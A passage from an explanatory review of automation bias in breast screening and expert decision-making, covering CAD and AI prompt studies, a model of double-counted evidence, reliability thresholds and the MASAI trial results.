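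This is better evidence than the comparison of two separate groups, and the loss is much smaller, about 7 points. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) mention Taplin's result when discussing why the radiologists in their registry study who read both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity with it.

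A missing mark can lead a reader to dismiss a cancer she has seen. She may notice a doubtful spot, find that the software has not marked it, and decide that it is harmless. Researchers who watched readers at work saw some of them use a missing mark as a reason not to recall, which is against the instructions. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues describes a subtler version that follows the instructions. A reader who knows that marks are coming may provisionally clear a borderline case that she would have recalled on her own, expecting the software to alert her if the spot matters. If no mark appears, the provisional decision stands. The missing mark has in effect settled the case, even though she never dropped a suspicion because of it. Telling readers not to be swayed by missing marks therefore wouldn't prevent this.

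### False marks that readers follow, and marks they dismiss

Readers also act on marks they should dismiss. Researchers observed one reader who said of a woman with dense breasts that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that with the prompt a recall was likely. Since most marks are false, this habit mostly produces false alarms.

In *CAD in mammography* (2008), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues used the paper forms from an experiment by Taylor and colleagues to measure how CAD marks affected readers' decisions about individual spots. In that experiment, 50 readers had drawn the position of everything they found suspicious, once with CAD and once without. When the readers could see a false CAD mark, they were 12.3 percentage points more likely to note the harmless spot beneath it and 4.9 points more likely to rate it as suspicious. Marks on real cancers raised the share of suspicious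 ratings by only 2.8 points.

All these forms came from women with cancer, so the figures do not measure false alarms among healthy women. Excluding the 14 cancers that every reader caught both times, about 13.5% of the recalls were for a spot that was not the cancer. CAD made no difference to how often this happened. Most studies count such a recall as a cancer found, even though the follow-up tests may examine the wrong place.

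Readers vary widely in how they react to the same marks. In the Italian experiment by Ciatto and colleagues, all 19 radiologists recalled more healthy women with CAD, but the relative increase ranged from 5% to 94%. Recalls could not fall under the scoring rule, so the spread is more informative than the universal increase.

Experience should push readers the other way, towards dismissing almost every mark. On the most optimistic view of CAD that Lehman and colleagues considered, for every 1,000 women, radiologists find one extra cancer and must dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about five marks on cancers she would otherwise miss, along with 10,000 to 20,000 false marks. She would learn which five these were only if she acted on them.

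Readers are therefore right to dismiss nearly all marks, but after doing so thousands of times they may dismiss a correct one too. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues note many instances in which readers judged a correctly marked cancer less accurately with CAD than without it. They suggest that a correct mark loses its value when it appears among obviously wrong ones.

The spot-by-spot data show, however, that CAD influenced readers' decisions, so it could do more harm than wasting their time. The 45 less obvious cancers contained 82 cancerous spots. With CAD, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to rate a spot as suspicious if it was correctly marked and 3.7 percentage points less likely if it had no correct mark. Both changes were statistically significant. The average over all 82 spots barely changed, which is why the original analysis found no effect.

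In an American experiment, Bin Zheng and colleagues had seven radiologists read digitised mammograms once without marks and under four sets of marks that differed in how many cancers they missed and how many false alarms they contained. According to the handbook chapter, worse marks led the radiologists to miss more cancers in unmarked areas. Because the researchers controlled the quality of the marks, this supports a causal effect more directly than comparing whichever cancers the software happened to miss, though the experiment had only seven readers.

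### Searching less because the machine is also looking

A reader who expects the machine to find abnormalities may search less carefully. Her decisions alone cannot distinguish this from reinterpretation, because she clears the mammogram whether she never looked at the cancer or saw it and dismissed it. Eye tracking can help distinguish the two by showing where she looked.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without assistance, then judged the same 60 at least six weeks later with a commercial AI system that outlined suspicious areas and scored each one on a scale up to 100. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women.

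On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. Hall quotes the researchers' interpretation that the readers searched less and paused less often when the AI failed to highlight the right area.

That may be part of the explanation, but a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems small beside a 32-point drop in sensitivity. An average over the whole image also cannot show whether a reader looked at the cancer. Some readers quite possibly saw the cancer but dismissed it. In addition, everyone read unaided first and with AI second, so any general change between the two rounds would look like an effect of the AI.

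Surprisingly, readers cleared more of the falsely flagged healthy women when they could see the AI's flags. The healthy women in this set were hard to clear, and readers correctly cleared only 21% of those the AI had falsely flagged when working unaided, compared with 39% when they saw the flags. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these women's mammograms, in which the AI had outlined three areas and scored them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. Readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would explain the improvement on healthy women and some of the loss on cancers.

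Prompts also took time to check. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. Lowering the AI's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers would produce more prompts, so clinics would save less time than they hope to.

Looking less at parts of the image isn't necessarily harmful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) also used eye tracking and found that radiologists read more accurately with AI while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Average sensitivity and specificity were similar with and without AI, so the gain was in how well the radiologists' ratings separated cases with cancer from those without. Focusing on the areas the AI highlights saves radiologists effort when those are the right areas, but it leads them to miss cancers the AI didn't highlight.

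### Are better readers less affected?

A reanalysis of the CAD experiment by Taylor and colleagues suggests that good readers do not ignore bad prompts. The experiment had found no detectable average effect of CAD. Its 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 other breast clinicians) had each judged 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer, both with and without CAD.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, started by giving each cancer a difficulty score, the share of readers who missed it without CAD. Eighteen of the 60 cancers scored zero, because everyone caught them. They then gave each reader an ability score:

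ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76 without CAD.

Next, the researchers fitted two statistical models, one for readings with CAD and one for readings without, that predicted the chance of a reader catching a cancer from the reader's ability and the cancer's difficulty. The difference between the two predictions estimated CAD's effect for every combination of reader and cancer. When they plotted these effects, CAD appeared to help most readers on easier cancers and to hinder the best readers on harder ones. They used the plot to choose cutoffs of 0.65 for ability and 0.5 for difficulty, then compared the resulting groups using the raw decisions.

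With CAD, sensitivity rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) for the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easier cancers. It fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7) for the 6 most discriminating readers on the 15 harder cancers.

The average effect can be near zero despite both results because the groups differ so much in size. The 44 readers and 45 cancers make 1,980 readings, so a gain of 1.6% is about 32 extra detections. The 6 readers and 15 cancers make only 90 readings, so a loss of 14.5% is about 13 detections. The net gain is 19 detections out of 3,000 cancer readings, or 0.6 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The remaining readings could easily add to this gain or cancel it. A clinic with more expert readers, or a test with more difficult cancers, could get a clearly negative average from the same software.

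CAD's misses on the harder cancers may explain the pattern. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, where readers most needed help. Without CAD, the six best readers caught 40% of the harder cancers and weaker readers caught only 29%, so the best readers had more detections to lose.

Still, the evidence is weak. The result for the best readers depends on about 13 decisions by six people on 15 cancers. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effect changed sign, which tends to make the difference between groups look larger and more certain than it is. They called the analysis exploratory. The six readers were also classed as the best partly because of their unaided scores in this same experiment, and people who do unusually well once tend to do less well the next time, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues didn't think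 this was a serious problem because ability was not significantly related to sensitivity, but the P value was 0.08, which isn't very reassuring.

The evidence for the missing-marks explanation is also incomplete. When the researchers repeated the comparison separately for correctly marked and incorrectly marked cancers, they found no statistically significant effect in either group. The spot-by-spot analysis of the same experiment scored readers over both sessions to reduce the effect of lucky first scores. It again suggested that the top 10 to 20% of readers did worse with CAD on some cancers, but the software had marked those cancers correctly. If CAD really does make the best readers worse, distraction by its many false marks may be as much a cause as the missing marks. Testing the idea properly would require new readers, with the groups fixed in advance.

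Experience, as opposed to measured ability, seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

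| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Even the very experienced ones got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

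Part of the gap between the columns is the benefit of good advice, so bad advice does not account for all of it. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with radiologists reading without AI. If unaided radiologists would have got, say, 60% right, the correct suggestions raised their accuracy and the wrong ones lowered it.

The experiment does allow a comparison with the supposed machine, whose suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. Weighting the table's figures by the 28 correct and 12 incorrect suggestions gives overall scores of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The two less experienced groups would have done better by copying every suggestion. This supports the weak claim for these radiologists on this task, although the researchers had set the machine's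 accuracy. It is unknown whether the radiologists also did worse than they would have done alone, as the strong claim requires.

### How often is the machine wrong?

A serious objection to several of these experiments is that researchers deliberately filled them with machine errors to study what happens when the machine is wrong. CAD had failed on 20 of the 30 cancers in the 2004 experiment, and the AI had missed 14 of 40 in the eye-tracking experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another recent test, with six radiologists and 200 examinations, in which the investigators altered 30% of the AI's recommendations. Results like these measure the harm when the machine errs, but the net effect of using it also includes the help it gives when it is right.

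Gommers, who led the 2025 eye-tracking study, accepted in a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release that relying on wrong AI suggestions could lead to missed cancers. But she argued that the risk is fairly low because AI can now read mammograms about as well as radiologists do.

The objection can be put as a sum. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the machine misses, *g* the rise in the reader's sensitivity on cancers that it marks, and *h* the fall on cancers that it misses. The net change in sensitivity is then

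(1 − *m*) × *g* − *m* × *h*

and assistance breaks even when *m* equals *g* / (*g* + *h*). The spot-by-spot CAD data fit this well. The software had correctly marked 48 of the 82 cancerous spots, where readers gained 2.0 points, and had failed on 34, where they lost 3.7. The result is a net loss of 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. If the software had failed on only a fifth of the spots and readers had reacted in the same way, they would have gained about 0.9 points.

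For modern AI, suppose that readers' detection rate falls by 32 percentage points on cancers the AI misses, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, and rises by 5 points on those it marks. The 5-point gain is an assumption. Assistance then breaks even if the AI misses about 13.5% of cancers, or roughly one in seven. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports a study by Milch and colleagues in which one AI system missed 25.6% of cancers when only its "elevated risk" category counted as positive, and 6% when "intermediate risk" counted too. In 10,000 women with 50 cancers, readers would find about two fewer cancers than without assistance at the first setting, and between one and two more at the second.

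The second setting's drawback is that the AI would flag 41.8% of all women, most of them healthy. Without the flags, readers would have cleared roughly 4,100 of these healthy women. If the flags led readers to recall just one in 50 of them, there would be about 80 extra false alarms, or around 60 for each additional cancer found.

The answer depends just as much on how strongly readers react to a missing prompt. If the loss were 7 points, as Taplin's team found, instead of 32, the machine could miss 40% of cancers before assistance did more harm than good. The 32-point loss may be unusual, because a missing prompt can only make readers lose cancers they would have caught alone. Reading alone, the readers in Taib's experiment caught 71% of the AI's misses, while those in Taplin's caught 37% of the unmarked masses.

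Readers may react differently in a clinic than in a laboratory. A machine that is rarely wrong gives them more reason to trust it, so they could become more likely to overlook the cancers it misses as those misses become less common. Cancer is also far rarer in a clinic than among the mammograms that Taib and colleagues used, where the rate was two-thirds. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard visual search researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), puts the rate in North American screening at about 0.4% and notes that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer.

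## When would theory predict that an assisted expert does worse than both?

An expert who used a machine's output perfectly would always do at least as well as either she or the machine would alone, because she could ignore the output when it was worthless and copy it when the machine was better than she was. An assisted expert who does worse than both must therefore be misusing the output somehow. Careless searching alone can't explain it. A reader who relaxes because a machine is also checking the image may do worse than she would unaided, but she could still equal the machine by copying it.

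Amin and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equation:

gain from assistance = value of the machine's new information − penalty for misuse

The gain is the expert's expected loss when she works alone minus her expected loss with the machine, where "loss" measures how bad her errors are. The value of the new information is what a perfect reasoner with the expert's knowledge would gain from the machine's output. It can be zero but not negative. The penalty measures how far the expert's actual decisions are from those of a perfect reasoner with the same information. The equation holds for several common ways of scoring errors, including squared error, and for any kind of misuse. It gives a prediction only once we specify what mistake the expert makes, because otherwise the penalty could be any size.

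### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. In one of their examples, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and a machine each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A patient with one flag has only a 6.5% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. If the doctor and the machine rely on separate evidence and both flag her, the chance rises to 83%.

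Suppose instead that the doctor and the machine both rely on the same shadow on the same X-ray, and that they flag exactly the same patients. The second flag adds no information, so the chance of illness is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two flags as independent will believe it is 83%. If she treats everyone whose chance of illness seems to be above 50%, she will treat about 14 healthy people for each sick one. Under the same rule, neither the doctor nor the machine working alone would have treated any of them if the chance had been calculated correctly.

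The doctor in this example mistakenly takes agreement as confirmation, so the pair makes errors that neither would have made separately, even though they never disagree.

### The model

In the full model, the expert estimates an unknown number, and her loss is the square of her error. Three precisions describe how much is known. A precision is one divided by the variance of the errors, so a higher precision means smaller errors.

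- *t*0 is the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the case, such as how common a disease is.
- *t*H is the precision of the expert's own evidence.
- *t*A is the precision of the machine's evidence.

The fourth quantity is the overlap, λ, the share of the machine's information that the expert already has. Amin and colleagues treat the evidence as a large pool of small clues, and the expert and the machine each average the clues they have. If λ is 0.85, the expert already has 85 of every 100 clues the machine used.

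The expert in the model is otherwise very competent. She knows how common the condition is and how accurate she and the machine are, and she weights each opinion by its accuracy. Her only error is to treat the two averages as independent. If *T* stands for *t*0 + *t*H + *t*A, the expected losses are:

- expert alone: 1 / (*t*0 + *t*H)
- machine alone: 1 / (*t*0 + *t*A)
- assisted expert: 1 / *T* + 2λ*t*A / *T*²

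The first part of the assisted expert's loss, 1 / *T*, is the loss she would have if the two opinions were independent. The second part is the extra loss from overlap, which arises because the machine's opinion gives her less new information and because she counts shared clues twice.

Suppose the overlap is complete, so that the machine's answer is an exact copy of the expert's and adds no information. Let all three precisions be 1. The best estimate gives half the weight to prior knowledge and half to the evidence, for an expected squared error of (1/2)² + (1/2)², or 0.5. An expert who treats the two answers as independent evidence becomes too confident in her original judgment. She gives a third of the weight to prior knowledge and two thirds to the evidence, which raises her expected squared error to (1/3)² + (2/3)², or about 0.556.

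The table keeps all three precisions at 1 and varies the overlap. Lower figures are better.

| Overlap | Expert alone or machine alone | Assisted expert, perfect use | Assisted expert who double-counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.433 |
| 0.67 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.482 |
| 0.85 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.522 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.556 |

At an overlap of 0.85, the assisted expert does worse than either the expert or the machine alone. The machine's new information would reduce a perfect reasoner's error by about 0.02, but this expert's misuse of it adds about 0.04. When the expert and the machine are equally precise, this happens at any overlap λ above 0.75, because the assisted expert's error, 1/3 + 2λ/9, then exceeds the 1/2 that either would have alone.

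The harm is small, though. Taking square roots gives the size of her typical error, which is about 2% larger at an overlap of 0.85 and 5% larger at complete overlap. A study would need many cases to detect a difference that small.

### How good is the machine when this happens?

Two thresholds determine the ranking of expert, machine and pair as the machine improves. Assistance beats the expert alone when

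*t*A > (*t*0 + *t*H)(2λ − 1)

If the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative and even a very weak machine helps. Above one half, a weak machine does harm because it mostly repeats what the expert knows. The machine alone beats the assisted expert when

*t*A > [*t*H − 2λ*t*0 + √((*t*H − 2λ*t*0)² + 8λ*t*H(*t*0 + *t*H))] / 4λ

With an overlap of 0.67 and *t*0 and *t*H again equal to 1, the first threshold is 0.68 and the second is about 1.10. Below 0.68, assistance makes the expert worse, though she still beats the machine. Between 0.68 and 1.10, the assisted expert beats both the unassisted expert and the machine. Above 1.10, the machine alone does best.

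At an overlap of 0.85, the thresholds come in the opposite order. The machine overtakes the assisted expert at about 0.90, but assistance doesn't start to help the expert until 1.40. For any machine between those values, the assisted expert does worse than both the machine alone and the unassisted expert. Amin and colleagues ask which arrangement is best at each point and don't report this range, but it follows from their two thresholds.

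The upper part of that range is impossible under the model's assumptions. The expert and machine cannot share more clues than the expert has, so the overlap can be at most *t*H / *t*A. At an overlap of 0.85, this limits the machine's precision to about 1.18, so the pair does worse than both when the machine's precision is between about 0.90 and 1.18. This is a middle band of ability, from a little worse than the expert to a little better. A much weaker machine can still make the expert worse, but the pair will beat the machine.

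The band also depends on how much the expert's evidence adds to what was known beforehand. It exists only when the overlap exceeds

1/2 + *t*H / (2(*t*0 + *t*H))

The cutoff is 0.90 if the expert's evidence is four times as precise as prior knowledge, and 0.60 if it is a quarter as precise. Double-counting does harm by giving too little weight to prior knowledge, which an expert with very strong evidence hardly needs.

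If this model is right, researchers won't find cases where the assisted expert does worse than both by comparing areas under the ROC curve. That area depends only on how well a reader ranks cases from least to most suspicious, and prior knowledge that applies equally to every case doesn't affect the ranking. Setting *t*0 to zero in the formula raises the cutoff to 1, which the overlap cannot exceed, so double-counting never makes the assisted expert's ranking worse than both her unaided ranking and the machine's. It can make her ranking worse than her unaided one if the machine is weak enough, which would be consistent with the smaller ROC areas in two of the registry studies of CAD. When the assisted expert does worse than both, it is because she overreacts to the evidence. In screening, where cancer is rare, that would mostly mean recalling too many women.

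Amin and colleagues also conclude that if machines keep improving and people do not get better at using them, the machine alone eventually becomes the best choice, whatever the overlap. This assumes that the machine can keep finding new clues. If it lacks access to some of the expert's evidence, such as what a patient tells her in person, it may run out of clues before it overtakes the pair. The model also assumes that the overlap stays stable as machines improve, because a machine drawing more clues at random from the same pool will keep finding the same share that the expert already knows. New kinds of data, or a change in what experts pay attention to, would change the overlap.

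The proposed remedies follow from the formula. Developers could lower the overlap by training machines to predict what experts miss. Better displays or training for experts could help them see which part of the output is new.

### Do radiologists treat AI advice as independent?

The best evidence for the model's central assumption comes from an experiment with chest X-rays. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in July 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to judge cases drawn from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI system's probabilities for various abnormalities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They gave their own probability for each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

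Some radiologists judged the same patient with and without AI. One group did so in sessions at least two weeks apart, so they would be less likely to remember the case. Another group always judged the patient without AI first. Because X-ray findings often have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.85. Statistically combining its output with the radiologists' unaided judgments raised this to 0.88, so those judgments contained some useful information that the AI's output lacked. Seeing the AI's output moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to it, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

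Average performance was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its predicted probability was in the middle of the range. The AI's output also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had confidently ruled an abnormality out. About 48% of the radiologists improved overall.

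To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist's final log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of disease) are a weighted sum of her own log-odds and the evidence from the AI. Correct use would give each term a weight of 1, provided that the AI term includes only what the AI adds to her own view. In the version that fitted best, the weights were 0.88 on her own log-odds and 0.26 on the AI term. The AI term in that version was the AI's evidence as it would look to someone who had not seen the X-ray. This means that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its output as independent of their own reading.

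The second error can push someone's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist looking at the X-ray puts the chance at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Someone who knew only the 10% base rate should raise their estimate after seeing the AI's answer. The radiologist has seen the same image, so she may well have reason to lower hers, because the AI's estimate is below her own. But if she treats the AI's answer as separate evidence, with the weights from the experiment, her estimate rises to about 59%. The radiologists in the experiment behaved much like this. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their average estimates, while the statistical benchmark for correct use would have lowered them.

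Underweighting the AI's evidence cannot by itself make an assisted expert do worse than both the unassisted expert and the AI alone. A radiologist who interprets the evidence correctly but gives it too little weight still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, though not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a radiologist always benefits from the AI's output. Fitted models without the independence error also did not reproduce the losses that occurred when the AI was uncertain.

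This part of the analysis calls for caution because the researchers did not preregister it. It also depends on the strong assumption that the radiologists' reported probabilities capture everything they saw in the image that bears on the AI's answer. The radiologists had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output, much less experience than months of clinical use would give them. They might have learned better habits with time and feedback.

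The experiment supports the weak claim, because the AI was more accurate than most radiologists and its help did not raise their average accuracy. It does not support the strong claim, at least on average, because assisted radiologists did no worse than unaided ones. For most individual cases, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, but this shows only that the assisted radiologist was worse than one of them, not that they were worse than both.

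The underweighting also matters for the model of Amin and colleagues, in which the expert gives the machine the full weight its accuracy warrants. Suppose the expert in the worked case, with all precisions at 1 and an overlap of 0.85, gave the two sources the weights from the chest X-ray experiment. Her expected loss would be about 0.491 instead of 0.522, slightly lower than for the expert or the machine alone. She would do worse than both only if the overlap exceeded about 0.93, and even at complete overlap her loss would be 0.508. Transferring the weights is crude, because the experiment concerned probabilities of disease and the model concerns estimates of a number. Still, the result suggests that underweighting the machine partly offsets the harm from double-counting.

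Other experiments have found the same reluctance. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking*, gave people an automated aid that indicated whether a signal was present and with what level of confidence. Even when the aid was highly sensitive, people combined its advice with their own judgment much less efficiently than pairs of people combined their judgments. This neglect can make people with an aid perform far worse than the aid alone, without making them perform worse than they would unaided.

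### How reliable must an aid be?

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had looked for a simpler threshold long before. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon compared people's performance with and without imperfect automated aids and estimated that an aid tends to do more harm than good when it is right less than 70% of the time. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain how Wickens and Dixon arrived at this figure and repeat the analysis in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

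Wickens and Dixon gathered 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each one, for example 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, 0 if it made no significant difference and −1 if it significantly worsened performance. They then fitted a line to the scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63 to 77%).

Rein and colleagues dropped studies that lacked a proper unaided comparison, added three others and measured the size of each effect instead of only its statistical significance. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they put the crossing point at 65%, but the interval widened to 39 to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. More seriously, only 2 of the 12 studies included a comparison in which the aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and involved people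 using the aid while flying a simulated aircraft. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossing point.

The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence about experts reading images one at a time. The figure also depends on what counts as a right answer. CAD put at least one mark on about 70% of healthy women's mammograms, so it was right only about 30% of the time if each woman counts as one answer. Counted by small regions of the image, it was right nearly always, because it left almost every region unmarked. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that warns air traffic controllers of possible collisions. The software easily passed the 65% threshold when they credited it for all the aircraft pairs it rightly ignored, and failed when they didn't.

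In the model of Amin and colleagues, the level at which assistance starts to help depends on the overlap and on how much the expert already knows. A machine that would help a novice may therefore only distract a specialist, which is a reason to doubt that any single figure would apply everywhere.

The older studies also indicate that overlap must refer to the evidence an expert actually uses, which may be much less than the evidence on her screen and may change with her workload. Wickens and Dixon included a study only if the user could see all the raw information that the aid used. If overlap meant the evidence available to the user, it would be complete in these studies, and the model predicts that a double-counting expert can never gain at complete overlap. Yet the aid helped in most of them, probably because people under time pressure do not take in everything in front of them.

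Related research covers the other kind of partial assistance, in which the machine does part of the work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect, the prediction that as a machine takes over more of a task, people perform better while it works and worse when it fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder.

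The prediction comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors, which covered 18 studies. The studies varied how many stages of a task the machine handled, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action, and how much it did at each stage. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but performance after a failure was worse and people were less aware of what was going on. Only nine of the studies measured how well people took over the task after a breakdown, and most participants across all 18 were students.

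Jamieson and Skraaning tested professional operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and found no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation) that the experiment was not a fair test. A valve in the simulated plant failed, whereas the prediction concerns failures of the system that assists the operators. The experiment also had few crews and no measure of routine performance. Wickens and colleagues conceded that the original studies lacked real operators in complex workplaces and called the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in a further response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

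Their objection about the valve seems correct, so the simulator result is weak evidence against the prediction. The prediction is that as automation increases, routine performance rises and performance after failures falls. Even if this is right, it does not imply that partial automation is worse than both extremes. Whether overall performance dips in the middle depends on how often failures occur and how steeply each kind of performance changes. The meta-analysis used only rankings, so it could not measure that.

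### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the expert gathers the same evidence with or without the machine. The mammography experiments suggest that she may not, and even a small reduction can matter when she also double-counts. In the favourable case with an overlap of 0.67 and all precisions at 1, the assisted expert's loss is 0.482, against 0.500 for the expert or the machine alone. If expecting help cuts her own evidence by a fifth, and she loses only clues that the machine does not have, her loss rises to 0.528, which is worse than both. A cut of about 8% of the same kind would cancel her advantage. If she instead loses shared and unshared clues in equal proportion, a cut of a fifth gives a loss of 0.494, and she keeps a slight advantage.

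Prompts probably cause the more harmful kind of evidence loss, because the places a reader neglects are mostly those the machine left unmarked, where she might have found something it missed. Fatigue or time pressure would also reduce the evidence she gathers, but they affect readers working alone too, so a comparison would have to include them both with and without assistance.

The model also assumes that no one learns. With enough feedback, an expert might discover that the machine tends to make the same mistakes she does, and stop taking its agreement as confirmation. Screening offers little such feedback because cancers are rare and the missed ones appear months or years later.

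Her skills might also fade. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels for precancerous growths. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of patients in whom they found a growth without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics pointed out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect this rate, and two secondary measures of detection did not fall significantly, so the drop may not reflect lost skill. If skill does fade, comparing an expert with and without AI will overstate the AI's benefit, because her unaided performance is worse than it was before she started using it.

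The largest gap is that nobody has measured the overlap in mammography, which Amin and colleagues list as future work. In their model, the overlap is the slope of a line that predicts the machine's score from the expert's unaided score among cases with the same true answer, so researchers who have both scores and later follow-up could try to estimate it. The overlap might be high because reader and machine examine the same images. It might be lower because readers may also have earlier mammograms or a patient's history, and the machine may use patterns that no reader notices. The readers tested by Taib and colleagues caught most of the AI's misses when working alone, so their evidence was not identical to the AI's, but that result is compatible with an overlap of either 0.45, at which assistance helps a good deal, or 0.85.

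## What do trials of modern AI in breast screening show?

CAD mostly searched for features that engineers had chosen, such as clusters of bright specks, while the AI systems now on trial in breast screening learn from past cases with known outcomes. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe a German system called Vara, which its developers trained and tested on more than two million mammogram images. They labelled the images normal, benign or malignant from radiologists' reports and biopsy results, and used later screenings to confirm the normal ones.

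Such a system also scores the whole examination, so a clinic can choose how often the system raises an alert. Vara's developers set its alert threshold to flag about 1.5% of examinations as highly suspicious. CAD marked the mammograms of most healthy women, so a reader has much more reason to take one of Vara's rare alerts seriously than a CAD mark.

On its own, a modern system is about as accurate as one human reader. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested one on 13,896 past examinations, including 1,254 from women with cancer. At the same specificity as the first reader, 97.6%, the system caught 68.3% of the cancers and the reader caught 68.6%. In the British comparison by Kelly and colleagues, the Google system was more sensitive than the first reader but had a slightly lower specificity, 94.3% against 95.2%. *ESR Essentials* cites a review of 16 studies in which AI outperformed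 radiologists in laboratory tests but only roughly matched the decisions they had made in ordinary screening. Radiologists may read better at work than in experiments. Past screening data also favour them somewhat, because the records may not include a cancer that only the AI would have flagged.

### MASAI: one reader for most women

Researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years of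 follow-up.

In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which radiologists could see from the start. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the system also outlined suspicious areas, but the outlines stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of their own reading. For roughly the highest-risk 1% of examinations, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

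| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
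| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9 to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and only seven more false alarms.

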